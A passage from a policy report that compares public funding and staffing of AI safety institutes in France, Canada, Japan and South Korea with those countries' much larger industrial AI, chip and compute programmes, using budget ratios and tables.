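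The difference from Britain is partly because the EU finances research for 27 countries, several of which can also test AI models themselves, while AISI does most of the British government's testing. The critics' staffing estimates are a better guide to whether the Office has enough money than any of these ratios. Expanding the two units from 71 people to the 200 Voss proposed would add €6 million to €13 million a year in salaries, less than a tenth of what the EU will pay each year for computing time from the gigafactories' first phase.

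## France: an institute without its own budget beside €109 billion of announced investment

France's safety institute, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA), is a joint effort by four existing public bodies and seems to have no budget line of its own. Nine days after the government launched it, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France. A ratio of the two would not be meaningful, because there is no figure for INESIA's budget and most of the €109 billion is private or foreign money.

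The French state put about €370 million a year into its AI strategy from 2023 to 2025. In September 2026 Inria, the national computer science institute and a member of INESIA, launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating AI. This is the sum that can be most clearly linked to INESIA's work.

### Four bodies and no new one

INESIA began on 31 January 2025, a week before the events around the Paris AI summit. In its founding statement, the economy ministry named the institute's four members and ruled out a new legal structure, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025). The members are Inria; ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory; and PEReN, a government team with expertise in regulating digital services. The General Secretariat for Defence and National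 Security (SGDSN) and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate (DGE) jointly steer the institute.

A public body can be well funded without legal personality. ANSSI has no legal personality but employs several hundred people, and Britain's AISI is also part of government. INESIA differs from both because the government created no new entity of any kind. Fabien Le Voyer, director of Inria's AI programme, said in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) that the members would instead work together under a common strategy. Their staff therefore still belong to ANSSI, Inria, LNE and PEReN, all of which have other work.

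The institute's steering bodies and members also overlap. ANSSI is part of the SGDSN, and the organisation chart in the DGE's *Rapport d'activité 2024* places both PEReN and the coordinator of the national AI strategy inside the DGE. The directorate that promotes French AI companies therefore helps run the institute that evaluates AI, and an outsider would struggle to separate what it spends on each.

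INESIA's remit is wider than that of most safety institutes. LNE (2025) lists three missions: evaluating the reliability and performance of models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulators. Le Voyer said the institute would cover all systems the EU's AI Act regulates, not only the most advanced ones. One of its first projects was a public ranking of language models on French-language tests, including questions from the baccalauréat, the school-leaving exam. A complete account of INESIA's costs would therefore include work that AISI doesn't do.

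### Money and staff since the launch

In February 2025, LNE described INESIA as "supported by France2030", the state's main investment plan, but gave no amount. The €13.5 million programme announced in LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) also comes under France 2030. The notice doesn't name INESIA, but the programme is probably connected to the institute because it fits Le Voyer's description, a year and a half earlier, of an Inria-led research programme on AI evaluation that INESIA would help to build.

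The notice gives no duration either. Spread over four years, the money would be about €3.4 million a year, roughly one-twentieth of AISI's £60 million. This comparison understates French spending, because AISI's budget covers its staff and computing, while the Inria programme is a single research project on top of whatever the four members already spend.

Other French research programmes are better comparisons. According to CEA's *Lancement du PEPR Intelligence artificielle* (2024), France 2030 gave €73 million over six years to a general AI research programme that Inria runs with two other public research bodies. The evaluation programme's total is less than a fifth of that, and about half the €25 million for a programme on greener computing, which the Secrétariat général pour l'investissement and Inria's *Lancement d'un programme de recherche pour un numérique écoresponsable* (2026) announced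 in June.

There is less evidence on staff. An opinion from the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, on the 2026 finance bill records 18 new posts for the SGDSN, while the High Commission for Strategy and Planning loses 25. The SGDSN was clearly a priority in a tight budget, but it also deals with cyberattacks, foreign disinformation and state secrets, so there is no reason to assume that any of the 18 recruits will evaluate AI models.

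Boero (2026) reported in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA* that the 2027 finance bill has no article on AI. That alone is weak evidence about INESIA's funding, since French finance bills fund most activities through broad programmes, and several of these could include money for INESIA.

Ariane, the French state's new authority for AI and digital technology, may be confused with the country's AI safety institute. Telecompaper's *French govt establishes new authority for AI and digital systems* reports that Ariane took over the work of the interministerial digital directorate. It advises public institutions on using AI and sharing digital services, so any budget it receives is government administration spending rather than funding for safety testing.

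### Who promised the €109 billion

Macron announced the €109 billion on 9 February 2025, the day before the summit. The United Arab Emirates made the largest pledge, €30 billion to €50 billion for a one-gigawatt data-centre campus. Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, promised €20 billion. These two pledges make up between 46 and 64 percent of the total, which was imprecise from the start because the Emirati pledge was a range. American, British and French companies promised most of the rest.

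The Emirati money is largely public, but not French. The main French public contribution would come from Bpifrance, the state investment bank, which announced up to €10 billion for AI by 2029. If the €109 billion includes all of that, French public money accounts for at most 9 percent of the total. Bpifrance invests by buying shares and making loans, so the cost to taxpayers should be well below €10 billion.

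Macron spoke of investment over "the coming years" and gave no common end date, so the €109 billion total cannot be reliably converted into a yearly figure.

### Sites, power and spending

By January 2026 the pledges had produced mainly sites rather than buildings. In *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026), the Ministère chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique counted 63 sites suitable for data centres, of which developers had secured 26. Thirteen developers had made announcements at the summit or at Choose France, the government's investment events, and more than three-quarters of them had secured a site or were securing one.

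Developers were looking for 28.6 gigawatts of electricity in all and had sites and grid-connection commitments for 5.8 gigawatts, or 20 percent. This does not mean that a fifth of the €109 billion had arrived, because the ministry's figures also include the Choose France pledges and give no amounts in euros. At the price of the Emirati campus, €109 billion would pay for only two to four gigawatts, so the ministry must have been counting many projects from outside the summit, or much cheaper ones.

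Securing a site is only an early step. The ministry gave priority to five sites that could each draw more than 700 megawatts, including Fouju, south-east of Paris, where the Emirati investors plan their campus. Even these need three to four years to reach that level of power. Chips are usually the largest cost of an AI data centre, and companies have little reason to buy most of them before there is power to run them. Most of the spending at the five sites will therefore probably come near the end of the decade, and by late 2026 companies had probably spent only a small part of what they promised.

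### What the French state spends on AI

The Cour des comptes (2025), the national audit court, estimated that the state spent about €1.3 billion in the first phase of the AI strategy, from 2018 to 2022. It found that the government had tracked the money poorly. The state invested another €1.1 billion in the second phase.

| State programme | Amount | Period | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy, first phase | €1.3 billion | 2018–2022 | €260 million |
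| AI strategy, second phase | €1.1 billion | 2023–2025 | €367 million |
| New France 2030 money | €655 million | to 2030 | about €160 million |
| Defence AI agency, as announced in 2024 | not fixed | ongoing | €300 million |

The rows may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice. The defence agency described in Research Professional News' *Government's third major AI announcement in weeks includes funding for fundamental mathematics* would cost almost as much each year as the second phase of the strategy, so a total that leaves out defence could miss nearly half of what the state spends on AI.

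France 2030's report on its AI projects gives a total of €3.3 billion for nearly 700 projects in fields such as health, farming, education and defence. More than €420 million of that went to training and research. The total is probably higher than the strategy's €1.1 billion because it includes projects that apply AI in other fields, and a hospital project, for example, may have only a small AI component. The strategy's figure is closer to spending meant to raise France's AI capability.

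Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced the €655 million in June 2026. franceinfo's *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires* (2026) described it as additional money, and EFE's *Francia invertirá 655 millones de euros adicionales en IA hasta 2030* (2026) gave 2030 as the end date. The yearly average in the table assumes that the state spends it from 2027 to 2030. The money is for infrastructure, computing, research, companies and industry, according to Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026). Four months after the announcement, Boero could not clearly identify it in the 2027 finance bill. The government may be redirecting France 2030 money that parliament has already approved.

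All this state funding is far below the €27 billion over five years, or €5.4 billion a year, that the government's own advisers recommended in a report it published in March 2024. French advocates of AI capability can therefore also complain about state funding. The €109 billion addresses their complaint only if private data centres serve the same purposes as public research and computing.

### Comparisons that could work

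INESIA has no budget of its own, but its members' staff still cost money. Using the €13.5 million research programme as a substitute would give a ratio of 1 to 8,070 against the €109 billion, wider than even the most extreme American ratio of 1 to 5,270. But that ratio would compare one French research programme with the plans of an Emirati fund, a Canadian asset manager and several American companies.

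The €13.5 million is more comparable with the €655 million, because both are France 2030 money announced in 2026. The ratio is 1 to 49, if both sums cover the same years. Both sums are new project money and exclude existing staff, so the ratio measures what the government recently added rather than France's total spending on safety.

A fuller comparison would start with the time that the four members' employees spend on INESIA. The table below uses invented staff numbers, an assumed cost of €100,000 a year for each full-time post, including overheads, and an assumed length of four years for the Inria programme. It compares the resulting total with the €367 million a year of the strategy's second phase.

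| Full-time posts | Staff cost | With the Inria programme | Ratio to the AI strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | €2 million | €5.4 million | 1 to 68 |
| 50 | €5 million | €8.4 million | 1 to 44 |
| 100 | €10 million | €13.4 million | 1 to 27 |

Real figures would need to count the salaries of Inria's researchers only once if the research programme pays them. They would also need to exclude LNE's product testing for paying customers, which is not a public contribution to INESIA. The fig​ures would also depend on the baseline, since Le Voyer said the members had been working together on evaluation for more than a year before the launch. All of their hours count toward France's capacity to test AI, but only the extra hours since January 2025 show what the government added by founding an institute.

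The state supports data centres in much the same way as it supports INESIA, with officials' time. By January 2026 a task force from the DGE, the investment agency Business France and the grid operator RTE was helping 52 companies to find land and power. Comparing the task force's staff with the people who evaluate AI models, a group that also includes DGE staff, would reveal more about the government's choices than any ratio that uses the €109 billion.

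### Thrift or low priority

The main argument for the French arrangement is that its members already had the relevant expertise. LNE had specialised in measuring AI systems for more than 15 years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations. A new institute would have needed years to build up that experience. ANSSI knows how attackers break into systems, and Inria has researchers in most branches of AI. A separate institute would have had to hire staff away from these three bodies or compete with them for recruits, while paying for its own management and offices. INESIA also let France join the international network of safety institutes quickly.

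Before INESIA existed, *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, a note from the think tank Institut Montaigne, argued that France had fallen behind Britain, the United States and Singapore and needed a dedicated AI authority. It proposed an evaluation centre in 2024 as a first step. INESIA, created in early 2025, resembles the proposed centre, but the larger authority did not follow.

The government nevertheless presented INESIA as an achievement. The Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, in *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), called it a first in Europe, although Britain had founded its institute more than a year earlier. Macron later invited researchers, practitioners and industry figures to the Élysée for a meeting on AI safety on 9 November 2026, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). The invitation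 suggests that he is interested in the subject, though such a meeting costs almost nothing.

The institute's lack of a separate legal structure is weak evidence of low priority, because it could still work well without one if it had a hundred dedicated staff. The evaluation programme's funding is better evidence. Inria and France 2030 back both this programme and the one on greener computing, but evaluation received about half as much. Different durations or needs may explain some of that gap, but it still suggests that evaluating AI was not among the government's main research priorities in 2026.

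Borrowed staff are also easy to lose. If a wave of cyberattacks keeps ANSSI busy, its managers can move people off AI evaluation without a budget cut that parliament would notice. AISI's managers face pressures too, but a cut to their £60 million would be visible.

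## Canada: a safety institute and a compute strategy announced in the same package

Over five years, Canada's 2024 budget provided C$50 million to create the Canadian AI Safety Institute and C$2 billion for AI computing, a ratio of 1 to 40. This comparison needs fewer corrections than most because one government announced both sums in the same document. In June 2026 the government promised the institute another C$50 million and added C$700 million for companies' computing, which brings the ratio of institute funding to computing funding to about 1 to 27.

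The institute's share of new AI money has hardly changed, though. It was 2.1 percent of both the package Justin Trudeau announced in 2024 and the new spending in Mark Carney's AI strategy two years later.

### The 2024 package

Trudeau presented the C$2.4 billion package in April 2024, shortly before the budget. The Government of Canada lists five parts: C$2 billion for computing, C$200 million for regional agencies to support AI start-ups and adoption, C$100 million for the AI Assist programme to help smaller companies build and use AI, C$50 million for workers whom AI may affect, and C$50 million for the safety institute. The other four parts total C$2.35 billion, or 47 times the institute's funding.

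The institute's funding runs for five years from 2024–25, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute establishment as part of Budget Bill 2024*. That averages C$10 million a year until March 2029. Spending in the first year was probably lower, because the government did not launch the institute until November 2024, more than seven months into the fiscal year.

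Two organisations share the institute's research. CIFAR, which also runs Canada's programme of AI research chairs, manages work by academics. The National Research Council, the federal government's own research body, carries out government projects. The C$50 million covers both, so only part of it funds the government's in-house capacity to test AI. An even split, for example, would give each organisation C$5 million a year. The National Research Council also runs AI Assist, which helps companies with AI and received twice as much from the package as the whole safety institute.

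### What the computing money buys

The government launched the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy in December 2024. *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity* (Government of Canada, 2024) divides the C$2 billion into three parts, each with a maximum rather than a fixed amount.

| Part | Ceiling | Purpose | Ratio of institute to this part |
|---|---|---|---|
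| AI Compute Challenge | C$700 million | New or larger private data centres | 1 to 14 |
| Public supercomputing | C$1 billion | Machines for researchers, government and industry | 1 to 20 |
| AI Compute Access Fund | C$300 million | Computing costs of small and medium-sized companies | 1 to 6 |

The access fund most resembles the institute's budget because it pays for continuing costs rather than construction. The public machines are the hardest part to classify as industrial spending, since academics who study AI safety may also use them. Excluding these machines halves the computing total and makes the ratio of the institute's budget to computing spending 1 to 20.

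By July 2026, the plans for the public machines were more specific. The OECD's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (AI SCIP)* (2026) lists C$705 million for one large supercomputer and C$200 million for upgrading existing systems, which together account for all but C$95 million of the C$1 billion.

### A cleaner comparison than most

Canada's ratio is still 1 to 40 when both totals are divided by five, at C$10 million a year for the safety institute and C$400 million a year for compute, whereas dividing the American CHIPS Act total by five reduces its ratio to a fifth. Both Canadian amounts are public money, and neither includes the other. The C$700 million for the AI Compute Challenge excludes what companies will themselves spend on the data centres they build under it.

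The ratio is also better evidence of priorities than most such ratios, because ministers settled both sums in the same budget. They could have doubled the institute's funding by giving it 2.5 percent of the computing money. They evidently thought C$50 million was enough to begin with, and the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) calls it an "initial budget".

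Canada also had reason to spend heavily on computing. *Federal Budget 2024*, a briefing by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, reports that Canada had less public computing than any other G7 country and that its 2021 budget had set aside only C$40 million for it. The C$2 billion was 50 times that amount. Part of the 1 to 40 ratio therefore reflects how far behind Canada was and how much the equipment costs, and would have existed even if ministers had cared a great deal about safety.

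### Buildings and delays

The computing money will also take longer to spend, because a supercomputer needs a site, a power supply and a competition to choose who builds it. The government first asked for statements of interest, which closed in 2025, and later opened applications, as HCAMag's *Applications open for Ottawa’s AI supercomputing program* reports. It aims to finish the machine in 2031, two years after the five-year period in the 2024 budget ends.

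The access fund has moved faster, but the Government of Canada (2026) was still assessing applications in May 2026, two years after the budget. That month it announced support for 44 companies and said more offers would follow.

The gap in actual spending so far is therefore probably smaller than 1 to 40. If, by March 2027, the institute had spent C$30 million, its share for three years, and the computing programmes had paid out a quarter of their money, the ratio would be 1 to 17. The gap would grow sharply once the government paid for the supercomputer, possibly after the institute's first five years of funding had ended.

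### Old and new money in Budget 2025

Carney's first budget, in November 2025, included C$925.6 million for "sovereign public AI infrastructure", according to Unpublished's *Carney's budget reveals $925.6 million plan to support 'sovereign public AI infrastructure'* (2025). Adding all of it to the C$2 billion would widen the computing ratio to 1 to 59.

Most of the C$925.6 million in Budget 2025 was probably not new. The OECD counts two public computing projects, which cost almost the same amount (C$905 million), as part of the 2024 package. In its June 2026 strategy, the government also put its existing investment in AI computing at "more than $2 billion". If the C$925.6 million had been entirely new, the total would have been over C$2.9 billion, which the government is unlikely to have described that way. Budget 2025 probably mainly set out a firmer plan for the public part of the 2024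 money and added a modest amount.

In the same budget, the government proposed letting the Canada Infrastructure Bank, a state-owned investor, put money into AI projects. Any such investments would have to be counted separately from grants.

### The 2026 strategy

The June 2026 strategy tasks the institute with tracking new risks, doing technical research and publishing transparent evaluations of AI models. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* allots C$50 million to expand the institute's capabilities for this work. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* describes the money as a top-up to an existing programme, so the total for the institute should reach C$100 million.

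The strategy does not specify which years the new money covers. If it covers five years from April 2026, the institute will have about C$20 million a year until March 2029, when its original funding runs out. Its budget will then fall to C$10 million a year unless the government renews the original funding.

Ten sums in the strategy appear to be new, and their total of C$2.36 billion fits the figure of more than C$2.3 billion in CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026). The largest are C$700 million for the access fund, C$500 million for regional agencies to help businesses adopt AI, and C$500 million for a fund that can buy shares in Canadian AI companies. Another C$400 million goes to health projects and health data, which may help hospitals more than Canada's AI industry.

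The C$700 million more than triples the access fund, to C$1 billion. The national AI institutes in Montréal, Edmonton and Toronto will share C$130 million for turning research into companies (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*). That is 2.6 times the safety institute's new money.

### A promise in megawatts

The November 2026 budget added a promise, with no stated cost, to help Canadian AI companies obtain 500 megawatts of computing, compared with about 300 megawatts of AI data-centre capacity in the whole country now, according to Scott (2026) in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*.

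Banks will not lend to data-centre builders until customers commit to large purchases, and the builders prefer established foreign companies to Canadian start-ups with little cash. The government seems to be planning to group start-ups together and guarantee a buyer for the computing they have ordered. Sean Mullin, a former adviser to the Prime Minister who helped design the 2024 compute strategy, told the news site BetaKit that the plan seemed aimed at a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

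The guarantees may cost taxpayers almost nothing if the start-ups pay their bills. For example, if the guarantees covered C$10 billion of purchases and the government expected to pay out 2 percent, the expected cost would be C$200 million. The institute's C$100 million would then be one-hundredth of the headline figure but half of the expected cost. The government has not yet settled the terms, so any ratio that includes the 500 megawatts would be a guess.

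It is also somewhat unclear what the money will support. Osborne (2026) points out in *Did the budget forget the internet… again?* that the budget does not clearly define "sovereign" computing. If American cloud companies can supply it, the guarantees may help Canadian industry less than the name suggests.

### The ratios

| Comparison | Industrial programme | Institute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
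| 2024 computing money | C$2,000 million | C$50 million | 1 to 40 |
| Rest of the 2024 package | C$2,350 million | C$50 million | 1 to 47 |
| Rest of the 2026 strategy's new money | C$2,310 million | C$50 million | 1 to 46 |
| Computing, 2024 and 2026 | C$2,700 million | C$100 million | 1 to 27 |
| The same, if all the Budget 2025 money was new | C$3,626 million | C$100 million | 1 to 36 |
| Rest of both packages | C$4,660 million | C$100 million | 1 to 47 |

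The best estimate of the ratio of institute funding to computing funding is 1 to 27, or slightly wider if some of the Budget 2025 money was new. The gap has narrowed since 2024 because the institute's total doubled while the computing total rose by about a third. The ratio of institute funding to all funding in the two packages is still 1 to 47, because the 2026 strategy put most of its new money into other areas, such as business adoption and shares in companies.

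Even the last row leaves out some industrial support. The Government of Canada's briefing note *Securing Canada's Global AI Advantage* records C$174 million that the autumn 2024 economic statement added for innovation clusters and the national AI institutes. Including it would widen the ratio only to 1 to 48.

### Whether C$10 million a year was enough

Yoshua Bengio, the Montréal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, welcomed the institute at its launch as "an important step". He also said that advances in AI made "substantial investment in AI safety research essential", but did not say whether he considered the institute's C$50 million substantial. His support is good evidence that leading researchers wanted the institute, but not that they thought its budget was adequate.

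The government's own strategy contains an argument for giving the safety institute more money. It describes low trust as one of the main obstacles to AI adoption, citing surveys in which Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI and half of Canadians saw AI as a threat to humanity. Ministers want 60 percent of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12 percent. If trust matters that much, 2.1 percent of the new money looks like a small share for an institute meant to find out whether AI models are safe.

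Ministers could answer that the institute is only one way to build trust, since the strategy also promises privacy and online safety laws, a certification scheme for AI products and free training. The November budget proposed C$176.3 million over five years for a commission to enforce the privacy and online safety laws, Osborne reports, which is more than the institute has received in total. Counting the commission as safety spending would narrow the ratio of safety to computing spending from 1:27 to about 1:10. But the commission will police how companies treat users and their data, so it won't replace an institute that tests advanced models.

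Osborne makes a different criticism, that the amounts in the budget show Carney's priorities. She contrasts its digital measures with C$50 billion for the electricity grid and C$6.5 billion for forestry. On her view, computing and safety are both short of money. Start-ups are also pressing for more computing capacity. Scott quotes Ali Asaria of Transformer Lab, who says "almost nobody has capacity available at any price".

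The institute's supporters therefore have to compete with companies that can point to an immediate shortage. Their best argument is probably that they are asking for little. Another C$10 million a year would keep the institute's budget from halving in 2029, and over five years it would cost about 7 percent of what the government added to the access fund in June 2026.

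## Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia: small institutes beside large chip and AI programmes

Canada stated its institute's funding in a federal budget, and Australia also states a sum, though a small one. Funding for the institutes in Japan, South Korea and Singapore is harder to find because these countries put them inside existing organisations and fund them through those organisations or through shared budget lines.

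| Country | Where the institute sits | Its money | Its staff | Programme it is compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | IPA, a government technology agency | ¥8.8 billion, one-off | 31, some shared | ¥932 billion of other AI money in two budgets | 1 to 106 |
| South Korea | ETRI, a state research institute | No reliable figure | About 30 planned | 9.9 trillion won AI budget for 2026 | None |
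| Singapore | A research centre at a university | S$10 million a year for the whole centre | Unclear | S$200 million a year for public AI research | 1 to 20 |
| Australia | The industry department | A$29.9 million over four years | Still recruiting | A$70 million AI Accelerator | 1 to 2.3 |

The last column can't rank the countries. Japan's figure covers nearly everything its government labels as AI spending, while Australia's covers a single scheme.

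### Japan: 31 people and a sudden ¥8.8 billion

Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024. The secretariat is housed in IPA, long known in English as the Information-technology Promotion Agency, though the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) now calls it the Innovation Platform Agency. Twelve ministries and five public bodies, including IPA, take part in the institute's work. Its executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo.

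Japan's Cabinet Office counted 31 staff at the country's AI Safety Institute (AISI) in April 2026, according to *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), its draft plan for strengthening the institute. The count includes people who also hold posts at IPA or at RIKEN, a national research institute, so fewer than 31 worked full-time at AISI.

The institute's known funding comes from supplementary budgets, which the Japanese government adds partway through a fiscal year. It received ¥380 million in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget and ¥8.8 billion, 23 times as much, in the fiscal 2025 one. The second sum is ¥284 million for each of the 31 staff, far more than their salaries could cost.

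Much of the money will go to outside organisations. *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a spending plan from the industry ministry (METI), describes how one part of the work will be funded. The Cabinet Office transfers money to METI, which gives a grant to IPA, which then hires companies. The companies are to produce guides and checking tools for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and benchmarks for testing models. The schedule runs to March 2027. The Cabinet Office also plans to pay a national research institute for work on the safety of robots that operate alongside people.

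The government has been unusually frank about the institute's past limits. In its April draft, the Cabinet Office concluded that the institute lacked the researchers and equipment to build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself. It had relied on its partners' results and, more recently, on contractors. It had also not checked AI systems for back doors or deliberate manipulation. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of people and money, which had left the institute mainly writing guides for companies. Although officials who want a bigger budget have a reason to stress such failings, the ones described are specific, and METI separately called the institute's staffing and budget weak.

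### Plans for 60, 100 and 200 staff

On 19 December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 staff at Japan's AI safety institute, roughly the size of the British institute. The Cabinet Office's roadmap sets targets of 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, with no date for reaching 200.

Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* described a draft national plan that called for "immediately" doubling the institute's staff from about 30, but the Cabinet Office still counted 31 the following April. By then it was asking ministries to lend 13 officials for one or two years each. Only three would work on AI security and defence. Five would work on guidelines, data quality and certification for sectors such as health care and finance, and most of the others would help run the institute.

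The institute also needs the pay and funding to keep specialists. In December 2025 a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party asked the government to let the institute pay more than civil service salaries, and to give it a stable operating grant from the Cabinet Office and METI. The committee also wanted developers around the world to commission the institute to test models before release. The institute's October 2025 agreement with Anthropic covers sharing information, developing tools and benchmarks, and discussing future technology, but not commissioned testing.

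The ¥8.8 billion is one-off funding, so it doesn't solve the problem of keeping staff. In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), published in July, the Cabinet Office again promises to "fundamentally strengthen" the institute and recruit technical experts, but doesn't say how much it will spend.

### Looking for the institute in Japan's budgets

The Japanese Cabinet Office's summary of the regular fiscal 2026 AI budget, *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, has no line for the country's AI safety institute. It puts AI spending at ¥502.7 billion, of which ¥1.1 billion is for governance. About ¥0.8 billion of the governance money is for research on making generative models transparent and reliable, and ¥0.1 billion is for studies under Japan's AI law.

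An earlier Cabinet Office summary, also titled *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, shows that officials had asked for more. It lists a request of apparently ¥680 million for the institute and its partners to work on the security of AI agents. Only about ¥200 million of the governance money in the final budget is unaccounted for, so that budget can't include the full request. The government probably funded the work from the supplementary budget, since METI's plan for that money covers the same subject.

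The Japanese Cabinet Office's *経済対策におけるＡＩ施策について（令和７年度 補正予算）* gives no separate sum for the institute in the supplementary budget. It lists the institute's expansion as part of a ¥34.1 billion line that also seems to fund shipbuilding robots and safety tests for self-driving cars. The whole AI package is worth ¥438.0 billion, including ¥24.0 billion for making AI trustworthy. Other items under that heading total at most ¥15.2 billion, which leaves about ¥8.8 billion. This matches the figure in the April draft, so the package almost certainly includes the institute's money.

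In its latest budget request, *令和９年度予算概算要求の概要* (August 2026), Japan's Cabinet Office asked for ¥100.9 billion in fiscal 2027 for a new programme on "vertical AI", meaning AI built for a particular industry or public service. The programme includes safety and risk evaluation of advanced AI, shared data systems, and projects that several industries can use. Some of the money may reach the institute, but the description is again too vague to work out how much.

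### Japan's ratios

Few governments have narrowed the gap between safety institute funding and other AI spending as fast as Japan. The ratio of the institute's funding to the rest of the fiscal 2025 supplementary package is 1 to 49. A year earlier it was about 1 to 435, with ¥380 million for the institute and ¥165.3 billion for AI as a whole.

But the supplementary money will mostly be spent in fiscal 2026, alongside that year's regular budget. The two budgets together contain ¥940.7 billion for AI. Subtracting the institute's share gives a ratio of 1 to 106, which is the better estimate. This ratio leaves out salaries that IPA and other bodies pay for staff they share with the institute, so the true gap is somewhat narrower.

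The ¥940.7 billion includes ¥94.0 billion to get ministries, hospitals, farms and businesses to use AI, so not all of it is industrial support in the ordinary sense. Of that ¥94.0 billion, ¥6.8 billion is for research on unmanned combat vehicles, an amount equal to more than three-quarters of the institute's funding. Counting only money for developing AI gives ¥816.4 billion, or 93 times the institute's funding.

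A single project accounts for much of this. The regular budget includes ¥387.3 billion for a Japanese foundation model (a general-purpose model that other developers can adapt) to control robots and other machines. *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (Tuoi Tre News, June 2026) reported that METI would provide the same amount for such a project. The match shows that this was the budgeted money going to a recipient, so adding the two figures would count it twice. Without the project, the regular AI budget would have fallen from ¥196.9 billion to ¥115.4 billion instead of more than doubling.

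Takaichi also promised in December to invest more than ¥1 trillion in AI measures "for the time being". That figure probably includes much of the money in these two budgets, so it shouldn't be added to them either.

The institute's budget is also hard to classify, because the government wants the institute to help industry. In the April draft, the Cabinet Office says the institute's purpose is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Its first task is to help good AI products spread, its second to make Japanese companies more competitive through international standards, and its third to prevent AI from endangering the public or national security. METI expects its part of the ¥8.8 billion to raise private investment in AI. Counting half of the ¥8.8 billion as industrial support would double the ratio to 1 to 213. That would probably be too strict, since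 a good benchmark can both reassure customers and find dangerous behaviour.

### Chips as trade and security policy

Japan's support for chip manufacturers such as Rapidus, founded in 2022 to make the most advanced chips in Japan, comes mainly from outside its AI budget. At most about ¥21 billion of the regular 2026 budget for AI development could be for chips, because the rest clearly serves other purposes.

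The Second Basic Plan projects ¥68.0 trillion of semiconductor investment by fiscal 2040. Comparing the institute's ¥8.8 billion with that figure gives a ratio of 1 to 7,700, even wider than the headline American ratio based on the CHIPS Act. But the projection covers many years and includes private money.

Even the public part would be a poor measure of how much Japan spends on AI. As with the CHIPS Act, not all the chips are for AI. A domestic factory is also partly insurance, because a country that imports all its advanced chips can lose its supply through a war, an earthquake or an export ban, and the factory may be most valuable in a year when AI companies buy nothing from it.

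Trade is the other motive. In the Second Basic Plan, the government distinguishes between "strategic autonomy", meaning not depending too heavily on any one country or company, and "strategic indispensability", meaning making things that other countries can't easily do without. Japan is already strong in chipmaking equipment and materials. If foreign chipmakers depend on them, Japan gains export income and some bargaining power, since a government that cut off Japan's supplies would risk losing its own.

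These aims have become more explicit. Jiji Press's *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) reported in November that the government will add AI to its revised national security documents, which will call for less reliance on other countries for AI and for technology that makes Japan indispensable. Ministers who fund a chip factory for these reasons are weighing it against other defence or trade policies, such as stockpiles, and hardly at all against a safety institute.

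The argument applies well to chip factories but less well to the ¥387.3 billion model project, which is AI spending by any definition. Japan's ratio of 1 to 106 includes very little chip money, so trade and supply security can't explain most of it.

### South Korea: a large budget and an unknown one

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside the state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). The institute has divisions for safety policy, evaluation and technology. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* described a plan to start with 10 ETRI employees and staff on loan from other institutes, then add about 20 people after 2025.

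Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported that ETRI had sent eight people to South Korea's AI safety institute, with 18 planned by January 2025 and about 30 eventually. The newspaper attributed the staff shortage partly to the institute's status as an ETRI affiliate, and said international cooperation was one area that suffered. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis, which should make it harder for a later government to close.

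Kim said the institute was "not a regulatory agency" and would try to keep safety rules from becoming obstacles for companies. The institute works with a consortium of companies and universities, and it aims to help Korean AI companies sell abroad. As in Japan, the government expects the institute to serve industry as well as find risks.

Industrial spending is much easier to measure. South Korea's 2026 AI budget is 9.9 trillion won ($6.7 billion), nearly three times the previous year's, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025). In August 2025 the government planned to spend 2.3 trillion won of 2026 funding on AI research and development, about double the 2025 amount, according to MLex's *South Korea sets sharp rise in 2026 R&D funding* (2025). That would be 23 percent of the total AI budget.

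Computing is a bigger priority. The science ministry planned to start building a National AI Computing Center in 2026 and to secure 260,000 advanced GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models. The 9.9 trillion won budget can't cover all of them. Even if the government spent the whole budget on GPUs, it would have only about $25,800 for each, with nothing left for buildings, power or any other AI policy. Companies must therefore be expected to buy many of the GPUs, or the purchases must be spread over several years. The 260,000 figure, like France's €109 billion, doesn't measure public spending.

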